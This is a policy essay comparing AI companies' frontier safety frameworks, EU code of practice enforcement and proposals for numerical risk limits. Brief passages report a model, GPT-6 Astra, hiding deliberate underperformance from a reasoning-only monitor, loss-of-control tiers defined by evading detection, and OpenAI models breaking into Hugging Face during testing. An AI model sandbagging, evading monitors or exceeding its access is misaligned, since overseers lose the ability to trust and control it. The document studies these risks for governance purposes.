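SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute both rank Anthropic and OpenAI highest and criticise companies for vague thresholds and for measuring themselves against competitors. But SaferAI places Meta a point above Google DeepMind, while the Future of Life Institute places it below. AI Lab Watch, another rating project, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues say the rankings differ because other raters also count things like research output and model cards. SaferAI rewards firm promises in the framework itself, and Google DeepMind's framework contains more phrases like "if deemed necessary".

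The ranking also depends on how the areas are weighted. SaferAI weights its four areas equally, and Anthropic's narrow lead over OpenAI comes from governance. Without that area, OpenAI would lead by about 33% to 29%. In risk analysis alone, Anthropic ties with xAI. On the security of model weights, METR credits xAI with including the subject, while SaferAI gives it 0% because xAI wrote only that it had "appropriate" standards. Both assessments are accurate, but a reader who saw only one would get a quite different impression of xAI's framework depending on which it was.

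The two scorings are also not independent. The Future of Life Institute took its four framework indicators from SaferAI, which also supplied the underlying evidence, though the institute's reviewers chose the grades. Their shared finding that companies lack a measurable risk tolerance is therefore partly one observation reported twice. In *Towards quantitative AI risk management*, SaferAI had already listed "the absence of a defined risk tolerance" among the faults of the OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic policies. SaferAI also helped to write G42's framework, which it later ranked third of twelve. Stelling and colleagues disclose this, and they publish their reasons and supporting quotations for every score, so readers can check G42's ranking. The Future of Life Institute keeps its reviewers' individual grades confidential.

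SaferAI's scores reflect a view of good risk management drawn from industries that learned from decades of accidents, a benchmark that SaferAI calls aspirational. Not everyone would deduct marks for the same things. A company that followed Koessler and colleagues' advice to rely mainly on capability thresholds, and kept its risk estimates private, would score badly on SaferAI's test of tolerance. *Safety Frameworks and Standards (2025)*, a comparison with international risk-management standards, counts capability thresholds among the concrete mechanisms that the frameworks have contributed.

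The Future of Life Institute's preferences are more openly political. Elsewhere in its index, it gives companies credit for endorsing a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Its reviewers also treat Anthropic's retreat from pausing as simply a loss. Williams and Freund came to see the same rewrite more favourably and would presumably have graded it higher.

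*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks (2024)*, which proposed grades from A to F, warns that many of its criteria are hard to measure objectively and that graders would have to make judgement calls. A difference of a few percentage points, or between a C and a C-, therefore means little. It is much easier to check whether a framework contains a probability of harm, since anyone can do so by reading it. The finding that none of the twelve frameworks sets a limit combining such a probability with a severity therefore does not depend on agreement about grades.

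The index's reviewers also received a background summary of the EU code, which describes Measure 4.1 as requiring "clear and measurable thresholds for acceptable systemic risk" for each identified risk. The code actually requires less, so a signatory could fully comply with the measure and still lack the risk-tied thresholds that the reviewers want.

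## How the EU code has been carried out and enforced

Nine of the 20 Seoul companies have also signed the EU code, in whole or in part. OpenAI has published a detailed account of how it follows the code. The account includes capability tiers and a promise of safety margins, but no probability of harm or limit on risk. The AI Office has had the power to enforce the underlying law since 2 August 2026, and it began by asking companies for information.

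### Who signed and who refused

In September 2026, the official list of signatories in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) had 21 companies. Eight also signed at Seoul: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. A ninth Seoul signatory, xAI, is listed separately because it signed only the safety chapter. Euronews (2025) reported 26 initial signatories in August 2025, and it is unclear why the later list is shorter.

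A company can be on the list of signatories without having accepted the rules on systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that neither has nor plans a model with systemic risk may choose whether to sign the safety chapter. The drafters expected the chapter to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, so it probably does not affect many of the smaller signatories.

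xAI said that it "supports AI safety" when it announced that it would sign the code's chapter on safety and security (The Standard, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*). It must show by other means that it meets the AI Act's rules on transparency and copyright.

Meta refused to sign any of the code. It argued that the rules would hold back innovation and accused Europe of "heading down the wrong path on AI", Euronews reported. In explaining why it signed, Anthropic praised the code as an example of flexible safety standards that preserve innovation.

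Meta still has to assess and reduce systemic risks under the AI Act and convince the AI Office that it has done so. It lacks the legal certainty that signatories get, but has more freedom to choose its method. The code requires signatories to define their tiers for a biological attack by capability, whereas a company outside the code could try to satisfy the AI Office with a simple limit on the yearly chance of such an attack. Meta's published framework uses catastrophic outcomes and test scores and does not set such a limit.

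### One OpenAI document for two laws

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*. The document is both the public summary of the framework that the EU code requires and OpenAI's framework under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026.

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) explains that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which has almost the same text, require developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework, with redactions where necessary. Under the EU code, signatories have to publish only a summary, and not in every case. Some of what outsiders can read about EU compliance may therefore be public because of the Californian law.

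California's influence shows in how OpenAI defines severity. Its definition of systemic risk includes a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's voluntary policy, severe harm starts at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The new threshold for deaths is at least 20 times lower, and the new threshold for damage is more than 100 times lower.

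Yet the upper two tiers for biological threats and hacking largely repeat the High and Critical thresholds of the Preparedness Framework. A company that derived its thresholds from an acceptable level of risk would have reason to reconsider them after such a large change in severity. OpenAI may believe that the same capabilities lead to harm on both scales, but it doesn't argue that in the document.

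OpenAI writes that it estimates the severity and probability of harm from hacking, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and from loss of control, but it publishes none of these estimates. It also writes that its hacking tiers incorporate "risk estimates and other suitable metrics", yet the published descriptions list only model capabilities, such as automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

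OpenAI sets no tier for harmful manipulation, the fourth risk that the code specifies, although Measure 4.1 requires measurable tiers for all four. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and argues that monitoring after release deals with influence campaigns better than testing before release. That may be true, since the damage from propaganda depends heavily on who spreads it and how widely, but monitoring is a safeguard and does not replace a rule for deciding when the risk is too high.

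The tiers for loss of control are new, and OpenAI also describes most of them as exploratory. A model in the second tier does complex, sustained work about as well as a human expert and can "reliably evade detection" across a variety of evaluation methods, including monitoring of its written reasoning. This definition is hard to apply. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released three months later, could usually hide deliberate underperformance from a monitor that read only its reasoning, but monitors that also saw its actions were much better at catching sabotage. Careful readers could disagree about whether that counts as reliable evasion.

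OpenAI describes how it allows for uncertainty. It treats the result of a single round of capability testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later get more out of it. It has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out, as with Astra's hacking skills. Both practices are sensible, but they apply only to capability. OpenAI promises "appropriate safety margins" in general but doesn't state their size or give an example of a margin for safeguards that work less well than expected.

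OpenAI's rule for accepting risk is circular. The company considers the "scale and probability of harm" and reviews the tiers for each kind of risk. If the residual risk exceeds acceptable levels, it withholds the model until further safeguards "sufficiently minimize risk". It does not specify the acceptable levels or say which safeguards go with which tiers. It also does not describe a separate test for a model's overall risk, although Measure 4.1 requires companies to explain how they judge that risk.

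On 31 July 2026, two days before enforcement began, OpenAI published *Advancing responsible AI across Europe*, a general account of its European compliance. It refers readers to the two frameworks and adds no acceptance criteria.

### What the other signatories have published

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 and was the first major developer to set out how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The framework also covers what Anthropic calls "other regulatory requirements", while the company's Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary.

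Anthropic's compliance framework at first covered hacking, weapons, and sabotage and loss of control. By July 2026, Anthropic (2026) described it as also covering harmful manipulation, which matched the EU code's list. The framework's tiers sort models by capability, and the Future of Life Institute described their thresholds as qualitative. When Anthropic announced the framework, it gave neither an acceptable level of risk nor a safety margin. It instead grades its overall risk in words in the Risk Reports it publishes under its voluntary policy.

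The division between the two documents matters because Anthropic can change the voluntary one more freely. Anthropic welcomed SB 53 as a guarantee that companies could not quietly abandon transparency practices, such as publishing a framework and test results, once competition intensified. Two months later, it openly dropped its voluntary policy's general promise to keep risk at acceptable levels.

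The public evidence for the other large signatories is thinner:

- **Google:** The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has a section headed "Summary of Risk Acceptance Criteria", which is the code's own term. Several of its critical levels refer to expected harm but give no figure. Its alert thresholds, set below the critical levels, work as a margin for capability. The critical levels cover each field separately and do not add up to a judgement of overall risk.
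- **xAI:** Its June 2026 framework repeats the code's main requirements but describes no tier and gives no size for a margin.
- **Microsoft and Amazon:** Both companies' frameworks, which are on METR's list, first appeared months before the final code. Their thresholds describe capabilities and set no probability of harm.
- **Mistral:** It had no public framework as of June 2026. If any of its models poses systemic risk, it owes one to the AI Office, so it may have written a framework that outsiders cannot see.

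Any of these companies might state a numerical limit in the full framework or Model Reports it sends to the AI Office. OpenAI's statement that it estimates probabilities suggests that it has at least some unpublished figures or verbal ratings. The public documents show only that these companies have not told the public what likelihood of severe harm they would accept.

OpenAI has promised to publish a changelog, with reasons, within 30 days of any material update, which should make later changes easier to follow. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out that without such records, outsiders cannot easily tell a justified revision from a weakened commitment. With a changelog, they could see that OpenAI had moved a tier, but not how much additional risk it had accepted by doing so.

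### METR's template

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a starting point for companies that want to see what a compliant text looks like. METR wrote it from the point of view of a fictional developer, with sample wording for some parts and blanks for others. A later version (November 2025) marks which passages come from the code, which come from SB 53, and which METR added itself, such as example methods.

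The sample tiers are easier to measure than OpenAI's. A model reaches the hacking tier if it has a 50% success rate on challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. It reaches the tier for automated AI research if it has the same success rate on eight-hour machine-learning projects, or if it more than doubles researchers' speed.

METR's tier for chemical and biological weapons covers models that significantly raise a non-expert's chance of making, acquiring or using a weapon that kills more than 100 people. This definition includes a severity and a relative likelihood. To make the tier measurable, METR uses three models from 2025 (Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think) whose developers had taken precautions because the models might have crossed a similar line. A new model reaches the tier if it does about as well on the same kinds of test. A company can check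 this easily, but comparing models doesn't give the probability that anyone will die.

METR then lists the safeguards for each tier. Before releasing a model in the biological tier, for example, the developer must verify that testers cannot find a universal jailbreak in thousands of hours of attacks, and it is not allowed to publish the weights. This is demanding and far more specific than anything in OpenAI's public summary.

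| Element | OpenAI's public summary | METR's template |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers for the four specified risks | None for manipulation | Blank for manipulation |
| Probability of harm in the tiers | None | None |
| Safety margin | Described for capability, no size | Described for capability, testing and safeguards, no size |
| Safeguards matched to tiers | No | Yes |
| Test of overall risk | None | Suggestions for the company to adapt |
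| Forecast of when a model will reach a higher tier | None | A range of dates for the company to fill in |

METR asks for explicit probabilities only in the forecast, with early, middle and late dates for the next tier. These probabilities concern when a model will gain a capability, not how likely that capability is to cause harm.

METR's note on overall risk contains the only numerical limit in this part of the template. METR points out that the code requires a process for judging overall risk but doesn't specify one, and the note gives three examples from other documents. The first is a tolerance of at most a 10% chance per year that a language model lets someone damage critical infrastructure. This has the right form, but "damage" could mean anything from an hour without power in one town to a month without it across a country. The limit also covers only one type of harm, so a company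 would need similar limits for the others and a way to combine them. The second example lists severe outcomes to avoid, and the third multiplies impact by likelihood.

METR warns that its sample safeguards may not be sufficient for their tiers, and that benchmark scores do not map clearly to real-world harm. A company could fill in the template carefully and still not know how much risk it was accepting.

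### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) sets out the powers that began on that date. The AI Office can demand documents (Article 91), evaluate models and require access to them (Article 92), and order corrective measures (Article 93). A company that breaks the rules faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market.

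The power to demand documents could matter most for acceptance criteria. If a company rates a catastrophe as "unlikely" in its Model Report, the AI Office can ask for the analysis behind that rating. In the earlier invented example, this might reveal that Birch's "unlikely" meant a probability a hundred times as high as Alder's.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers. He thought the requests were less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggested. The AI Office expected companies to have checked whether their models posed systemic risk, drafted their documentation, and either signed the code or met its three chapters in another way. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions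 on Article 55, which requires them to assess and reduce that risk.

On 1 September the Commission confirmed that more than 30 providers had received requests, as reported in TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act a más de 30* (2026). Some of the requests concerned safety, and others concerned copyright and transparency. Companies that give misleading answers risk a fine.

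Ten days later, a journalist asked about OpenAI's recent incidents. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order", and that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considered it new for the Commission to publicly raise the possibility of a recall over specific incidents.

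Recalling a model on grounds of risk would require the Commission to explain why the risk was too great. Its reasons could become the first official indication of what the AI Act treats as unacceptable, but companies would learn this only after one of them had released the model. If a limit were published in advance, companies would know it before release.

The AI Office has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cited a *New York Times* estimate of about 40 in the safety unit. That is little more than one person for each company that received a request, although most of the safety work should concern far fewer companies. The office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, and opened channels for complaints,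 whistleblowers and companies that build on other developers' models.

Members of the European Parliament have complained about the pace of enforcement. Axel Voss, a German conservative, said it was "not on the level" he would like. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the parliament, objected that the EU had learned from a company's blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face.

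That incident also exposed a gap in the law, because it happened during testing and, as Uuk notes, the AI Act generally exempts tests before a model's release. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, the Act is also not explicit about whether it covers a developer's internal use of a model. The code is broader, because under Measure 4.2 a signatory may continue developing a model only if it judges the risk acceptable. According to its public summary, OpenAI applies its process to released models and only "in some cases" to internal ones, where the danger is that a model evades its overseers.

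*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had moved on to questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Such questions can prompt a review of the decision to accept a model's risks, because OpenAI lists a serious incident as a possible reason for updating a Model Report. The AI Office could then compare the earlier justification for that decision with what happened.

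### Official guidance on who is responsible

On 28 October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on how to interpret Commitment 8 of the safety chapter, which concerns responsibility for systemic risk inside a company. The report concentrates on Measure 8.1, which requires companies to assign four tasks: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. It combines legal analysis with practices from other safety-critical industries and ends with recommendations, including a detailed checklist for the measure.

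This concerns who accepts a risk, but not how much risk is acceptable. OpenAI, for instance, says the board of OpenAI Ireland oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. It does not publicly assign the other three tasks by name, and refers readers to the Preparedness Framework, under which the chief executive or a delegate accepts the residual risk. A checklist could show the AI Office whether the Irish board has any real say in that decision.

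The report's legal method could also help interpret Commitment 4, which contains the rules on risk acceptance. The method takes account of each measure's wording and purpose, and of the principle of *effet utile*, which favours readings that give a rule practical effect. On that basis, a lawyer could argue that a company must do more than call its own criteria adequate, because otherwise the duty to justify them would achieve very little. The principle of proportionality, also part of the method, could instead support a company that considers numerical estimates too burdensome or unreliable, and neither principle sets a numerical threshold for acceptable risk.

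### Making companies' judgements comparable

The AI Office would struggle to compare companies even if it had every document. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that developers define their tiers and thresholds differently, test at different intervals, and leave different buffers between test results and thresholds. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that no major regulatory framework has defined "acceptable risk" in measurable terms or specified how to verify that a company has met such a standard.

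Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, proposes making the companies' decisions visible without dictating them. The AI Office would keep a public list of the points at which developers have to make value judgements, from identifying risks to monitoring a model after release. At each point, a company would state what it had decided and on what principle.

One of her examples comes from the testing of Astra. When the model refused a dangerous task during a capability test, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming that Astra could have done the task. This makes OpenAI less likely to miss a dangerous capability and more likely to see one that isn't there. The choice is defensible, but Martino Lena objects that it isn't labelled as a choice, so readers can mistake it for a technical detail. If every developer had to report how it treats refusals, the AI Office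 could see which developers were being cautious.

She thinks it "overly optimistic" to expect regulators to set fixed safety standards while the technology is changing so fast. She proposes that they instead look for patterns, such as one company repeatedly making more permissive choices than the others, and ask that company why.

The proposed list would improve on the present code, but it might show only how companies reach their decisions and not how much risk they accept, which is the most important difference between them. Alder and Birch could both report that they use graded words, apply a safety margin and weigh the interests of the public. Their entries would then match even if one company would accept a higher probability of a given harm before holding a model back. The AI Office could add a question about that probability.

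A search for outliers would also miss any risk that the whole industry tolerated. The workload is another problem for a unit of about 40 people, since Martino Lena herself expects dozens of such decisions for each model. And companies might write their principles after they have already made the decisions.

ChatGPT now falls under both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms and search engines. According to Uuk, Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface recommends that the teams enforcing the two laws connect their assessments and develop a shared risk matrix, a tool closer to a stated risk level. A risk matrix is usually a grid of likelihood against severity. If the Commission defined the grades of likelihood and severity and required developers to use them, "unlikely" would mean the same thing in every Model Report.

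Her aim is to coordinate two laws, so extending the matrix to rival developers would go beyond her proposal. It would also revive the dispute over a common scale, which the drafters had removed from the code. But companies could keep their own tiers and also report their risk estimates on the common matrix, provided its cells were narrow enough. A cell covering 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 a year would not distinguish Alder's 1 in 22,000 from Birch's 1 in 220.

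The signatories could agree on such grades in their Signatory Taskforce. According to the European Commission, they set it up to help companies apply the code coherently, and the AI Office chairs it. An agreement there might come sooner than a revision of the code, but companies would then be helping to write the scale on which the AI Office judges them.

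## Whether a numerical risk limit is feasible and what it would add

No government has told AI developers how large a chance of catastrophe they may impose on the public, and the developers have not offered a figure themselves. In 2024 the IAPS researchers suggested a limit of a 0.01% chance of a biological catastrophe that would not have happened without AI. Later proposals describe the form of a limit in more detail but don't give a number. The usual reason given is that nobody can yet estimate the risk from a model well enough to compare it with a limit. The results of researchers' attempts to produce such estimates in 2025 and 2026 are a fair test of that objection.

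### Proposals without a number

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), from the University of California, Berkeley, aims to help companies and governments do what they promised at Seoul. It recommends thresholds for eight kinds of risk, from weapons to mass unemployment. A model crosses the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it is "substantially more useful" to an attacker than the internet, scientific literature and technical manuals, where "substantially" means more than just detectably. This combines a capability threshold with a marginal-risk test and does not specify a likelihood.

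They would like likelihoods added eventually and offer a template, in which AI speeds up machine-learning research by y% and the likelihood of losing control rises by z%, but they give no values for y and z. They are more definite about safety margins. For a model whose weights the developer intends to publish, they suggest a threshold well below a human expert's ability, for example halfway, because safeguards on such a model are so unreliable.

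*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) reports on a meeting of experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. It defines each tier as an "X% chance of Y harm". To illustrate, it supposes that an 85% chance of fairly insignificant harm and a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable, while a 95% chance of the former and a 5% chance of the latter might be unacceptable. These figures only show how a grid of likelihood and severity works. Nobody could apply them, because they come without a time period or a definition of "serious". If "serious" meant 1,000 deaths and the period were a year, 1% would be a hundred times the hypothetical developer's limit of 1 in 10,000.

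Even these supporters of numerical limits would use them only for some risks. They would start with cybersecurity, where companies already report incidents and small attacks will probably give warning of larger ones. For harms that are hard to measure, such as damage to fundamental rights, they would define tiers by scenarios, or by capabilities if scenarios don't work either.

*Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, calls risk thresholds the most direct link between risk and its effects on society, but "currently challenging to implement". Aviation regulators can set a maximum probability of disaster per flight hour because they have data on past failures and understand how aircraft fail. AI developers lack both, so the association considers capability thresholds an effective compromise. Three months later, it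 reported an emerging consensus on a core threshold for biological risk, which it based on what a model can do.

The association also wrote that risk thresholds could become a more direct basis for decisions once robust estimation methods exist. Its objection is therefore mainly practical, and better estimates could resolve it.

### What a stated level would do

A limit gives a company's safeguards a standard to meet. The hypothetical developer could calculate that its filters had to cut the added risk 450-fold only because it had set the level of risk it would accept.

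A company that estimates the risks from hacking and from pathogens in expected deaths or dollars can see whether it is spending heavily on the smaller one. Koessler and colleagues concede that this comparison doesn't require a limit. But a company can carry on despite an alarming estimate. A limit fixed in advance makes that harder, because an estimate above it has a consequence.

Supporters also expect a numerical limit to restrain motivated reasoning. Capability thresholds do this too, as long as the company does not change them. A company that raises a capability threshold can say that it has learned more about the danger, and outsiders cannot tell whether it now accepts more risk. If it had published a risk limit, it would have to argue that the new threshold still met that limit, or admit that the limit had changed.

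Publishing figures also lets outsiders correct them. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, argue that specific numbers let experts pinpoint where they disagree, which qualitative assessments alone do not. If a developer publishes its assumption that 50 groups a year attempt an attack, a terrorism specialist who thinks the figure is 200 can say so, and everyone can see that the risk would be four times as high. But a precise figure can look more authoritative than it is, so a company would have to publish its assumptions and the range of its estimate along with the limit.

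Finally, a limit on risk lets companies replace a safeguard, such as a filter, with something cheaper or better as long as the risk stays below the limit. The burden falls on regulators, who would have to check each company's risk estimate rather than just confirm that it has taken the required measures.

### Objections and replies

A numerical limit could shift motivated reasoning from the choice of limit to the risk estimate, because the estimate's inputs are uncertain enough to adjust. Koessler and colleagues suggest dividing the estimate among several assessors. One might estimate how much a model helps attackers plan a biological attack, another how much it helps them obtain the agent, and others how much it helps them produce and release it. No single assessor would then know which answer brought the total under the limit. This would make manipulation harder but not prevent it, because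 someone at the company would still have to combine the answers. A regulator could also make its own estimate, but it would need expert staff.

Another objection is that AI, like electricity, has too many uses for its makers to answer for all the consequences. That is a good reason to narrow a limit's scope, which could cover only single events that cause large-scale harm and for which no other business that built on the model could be held responsible. Such a limit would cover a terrorist attack planned with a chatbot but not the loss of jobs to automation.

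People also disagree about how much a life is worth, how much weight future generations deserve and how cautious to be when the facts are unclear. Setting a numerical limit requires choosing a position on all three, but a developer already does this when it releases a model, without telling anyone which positions it chose. The disagreement is a reason to start the discussion early and to let someone other than the developer decide.

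The objection about unreliable estimates is the strongest, and it depends on evidence.

### A trial in cybersecurity

Murray and colleagues tried to calculate how much AI adds to the damage from cyberattacks. Several of them work at SaferAI, which had marked down twelve companies' frameworks for lacking a measurable risk tolerance. They modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable state agencies, using a procedure from a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025).

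The researchers estimated the expected annual loss in dollars from each kind of attack by multiplying four quantities: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a successful attempt. To estimate the chance of success, they split an attack into steps, such as getting into a network and then running malicious code, and estimated the chance of completing each step if the previous one succeeded.

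Small changes at each step compound in a calculation like this. In a hypothetical attack with five steps, each with a 50% chance of success, the whole attack succeeds about 3% of the time. If AI raises each chance to 70%, the attack succeeds about 17% of the time, more than five times as often. Errors compound in the same way, so if the true chance at each step were 80% rather than 70%, the attack would succeed about 33% of the time.

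The researchers first used threat reports, past cases and expert review to estimate the losses without AI. To estimate how a more capable model would change each quantity, they linked the quantities to two public hacking tests, Cybench and BountyBench, and asked experts what would happen if attackers had a model able to solve tasks up to a given difficulty.

Gathering the estimates was slow. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert had to make 50 estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. For every estimate, they gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay between them. The experts then discussed their answers and estimated again. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five imaginary experts, and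 a human expert checked the answers for implausible values. A computer then repeatedly drew random values from all these ranges to produce a range for the total loss.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of 2025 increased the expected loss, most of all for phishing. Sometimes AI brought in more attackers, and sometimes it made each attack more likely to succeed or more damaging, so a test of a model's skill measures only part of its effect on the expected loss.

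In the other two scenarios, espionage by the strongest attackers and ransomware against large companies, the expected loss fell. The simulated experts argued that AI tools would sometimes mislead or slow down attackers. But the researchers also point out that the estimates without AI included a small chance of very large losses, which raised the average. The simulated experts often gave narrower ranges, which lowered the average even where their best guesses had hardly changed. The method may therefore have got the direction of the effect wrong in two of the nine scenarios.

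In the ransomware scenario, the human and simulated experts' probability estimates differed by 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the estimates together compounded these differences. In some cases, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times as high as the simulated experts'.

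The human experts' answers also varied widely. One expert gave a value that was a third of the figure without AI, apparently having overlooked that figure, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty. A few very high estimates pulled the average total above the middle half of the results. In almost every scenario, uncertainty grew as the AI became more capable, so the estimates were least certain for the models where a limit would be most needed.

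Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet. They offer them as a starting point for criticism, which seems right. Two features of the method would limit its use even with better inputs. The hacking tests don't include social engineering (tricking people into giving attackers access), though several of the attacks depend on it. The scores also can't track changes in risk once models solve every task in both tests, though the best models of 2025 solved only 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench.

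The other problem is that the unit, expected annual loss, does not distinguish frequent small losses from a rare catastrophe. The expected harm in Google DeepMind's critical levels has the same limitation. A limit on catastrophes would therefore have to be based on the whole range of possible losses, not only the average.

### Biological misuse

Biological risk is harder to estimate than cyber risk, partly because biology has no equivalent of MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used public catalogue of cyberattackers' methods. Biological attacks are also rare, so there is little history on which to base a starting figure.

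Researchers have made more progress in measuring how much AI helps people with biological tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that language models can enable people with limited bioscience training to perform at or above expert level. "In silico" means on a computer, so the result does not show that the same people could grow a pathogen in a laboratory. It provides only one part of a risk estimate. Raman and colleagues note that novices' access to knowledge about biological weapons might be tolerable if they had almost no chance of using one successfully.

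After safeguards, the hypothetical developer's best estimate of the added risk was 0.01% a year, exactly at its limit. Suppose the number of groups attempting an attack and the model's effect on each attempt could each be five times higher or lower than the developer assumed. If both errors went in the same direction, the risk would be 25 times higher or lower than estimated, so the true figure could be anywhere from 0.0004% to 0.25% a year.

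A company can compare the average estimate from such a range with the limit, which here means it may go ahead. Or it can require the upper end of the range to be below the limit, in which case its filters would have to let through only 1 attempt in 11,250 instead of 1 in 450. Raman and colleagues mention both rules and add that the company should gather more data if the range overlaps the threshold. The stricter rule also gives the company a reason to study the threat, because learning more could reduce the safeguards it needs.

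### How much weight the estimates can bear

The stricter rule works only if the top of the range is an upper bound on the risk. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, drew on a workshop with 22 experts and concluded that many current methods may in effect produce lower bounds. Researchers can model only a small selection of the ways a catastrophe might happen, and the ones they leave out add to the true risk. A lower bound above the limit can show that a model is too dangerous, but a lower bound below the limit cannot show that the model is safe enough.

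It is also impossible to check the estimates against events. Insurers can compare their flood models with records of floods, but the catastrophes that AI risk models describe have not happened, and the models are meant to help prevent them. The workshop suggested partial substitutes, such as testing how much the result changes when one input changes.

The risk models also tend to treat their inputs as independent. Suppose a future AI model has a 10% chance of being able to help with each of two steps in an attack. The chance that it can help with both is 1% if the two abilities are independent, but 10% if any model with one ability also has the other. Related abilities probably tend to improve together, so assuming independence can understate the danger. Correcting this is laborious because it requires estimating how each pair of inputs is related, and ten inputs have 45 pairs.

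Some of these researchers instead favour setting limits with a Bayesian network, which maps how multiple factors, including defences, jointly affect the chance of crossing a risk threshold. The network makes the links between factors explicit, but the number of probabilities it needs can grow very fast. For example, a factor that depends on ten yes-or-no conditions needs figures for 1,024 combinations. A standard network also cannot represent feedback, such as attackers changing tactics after defenders respond.

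Rough estimates can still support some decisions. If several models built on different assumptions all show that one safeguard reduces risk more than another, a company can act on that even if their estimates of total risk differ tenfold. Participants in the workshop thought combining several weak sources of evidence could at least give the right order of magnitude. That could distinguish the invented companies Alder and Birch, whose remaining risks differed a hundredfold, but not two companies whose risks differed by half.

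Risk estimates are too imprecise for a company or regulator to approve a model just because its estimated risk of 0.009% is below a limit of 0.01%. But this imprecision does not justify keeping the limit secret or never choosing one, because a limit records how much risk someone is willing to accept, and a company can decide that without measuring the risk precisely. It could publish a limit of 1 in 10,000 next to an estimate of 1 in 400 to 1 in 250,000, and explain why it went ahead.

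A company can easily announce a risk limit that nobody can check precisely. Such a limit would still expose large inconsistencies, such as a capability threshold that makes sense only if the company tolerates a risk a hundred times its stated limit.

### When the baseline moves

Developers often use a marginal-risk test instead of estimating total risk, but the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes the choice of baseline as an open question.

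Suppose the yearly chance of a certain kind of attack is 0.5% without AI. Five developers each release two models a year, and all follow a rule that a new model may raise this chance by no more than a tenth compared with the best model already available. Every release raises it by the full tenth.

| Point in time | Yearly chance of an attack | Added by the latest release |
|---|---|---|
| Before any release | 0.5% | None |
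| After the first release | 0.55% | 0.05 points |
| After one year | 1.3% | 0.12 points |
| After two years | 3.4% | 0.31 points |
| After three years | 8.7% | 0.79 points |

All 30 releases comply with the rule, yet the final risk is more than 17 times the initial risk. The last release adds more risk than there was at the start.

The case for a moving baseline is the same as for OpenAI's clause on competitors, because withholding one model protects nobody if attackers can use another. But if five companies offer equally dangerous models, withdrawing any one of them changes little, so each company can say that its own contribution to the danger is close to zero, even though withdrawing all five would remove it. Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies also count the models they expect from competitors, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

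Raman and colleagues call it "bad risk management policy" to judge each open-weight release against earlier ones. Nobody can recall published weights, so a baseline made up of those models cannot later be lowered.

A fixed baseline, such as the risk without AI, avoids the drift but becomes harder to observe. Jackson and colleagues expect reliable data on attacks carried out without AI to become difficult to find as attackers start to use it routinely. Researchers might then have to run experiments in which some participants work without AI. A fixed baseline could also block a model that adds no risk beyond that of models already available. A regulator could allow such a release, but only if it tracked the total risk and could also act against the earlier models.

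### Five developers under one ceiling

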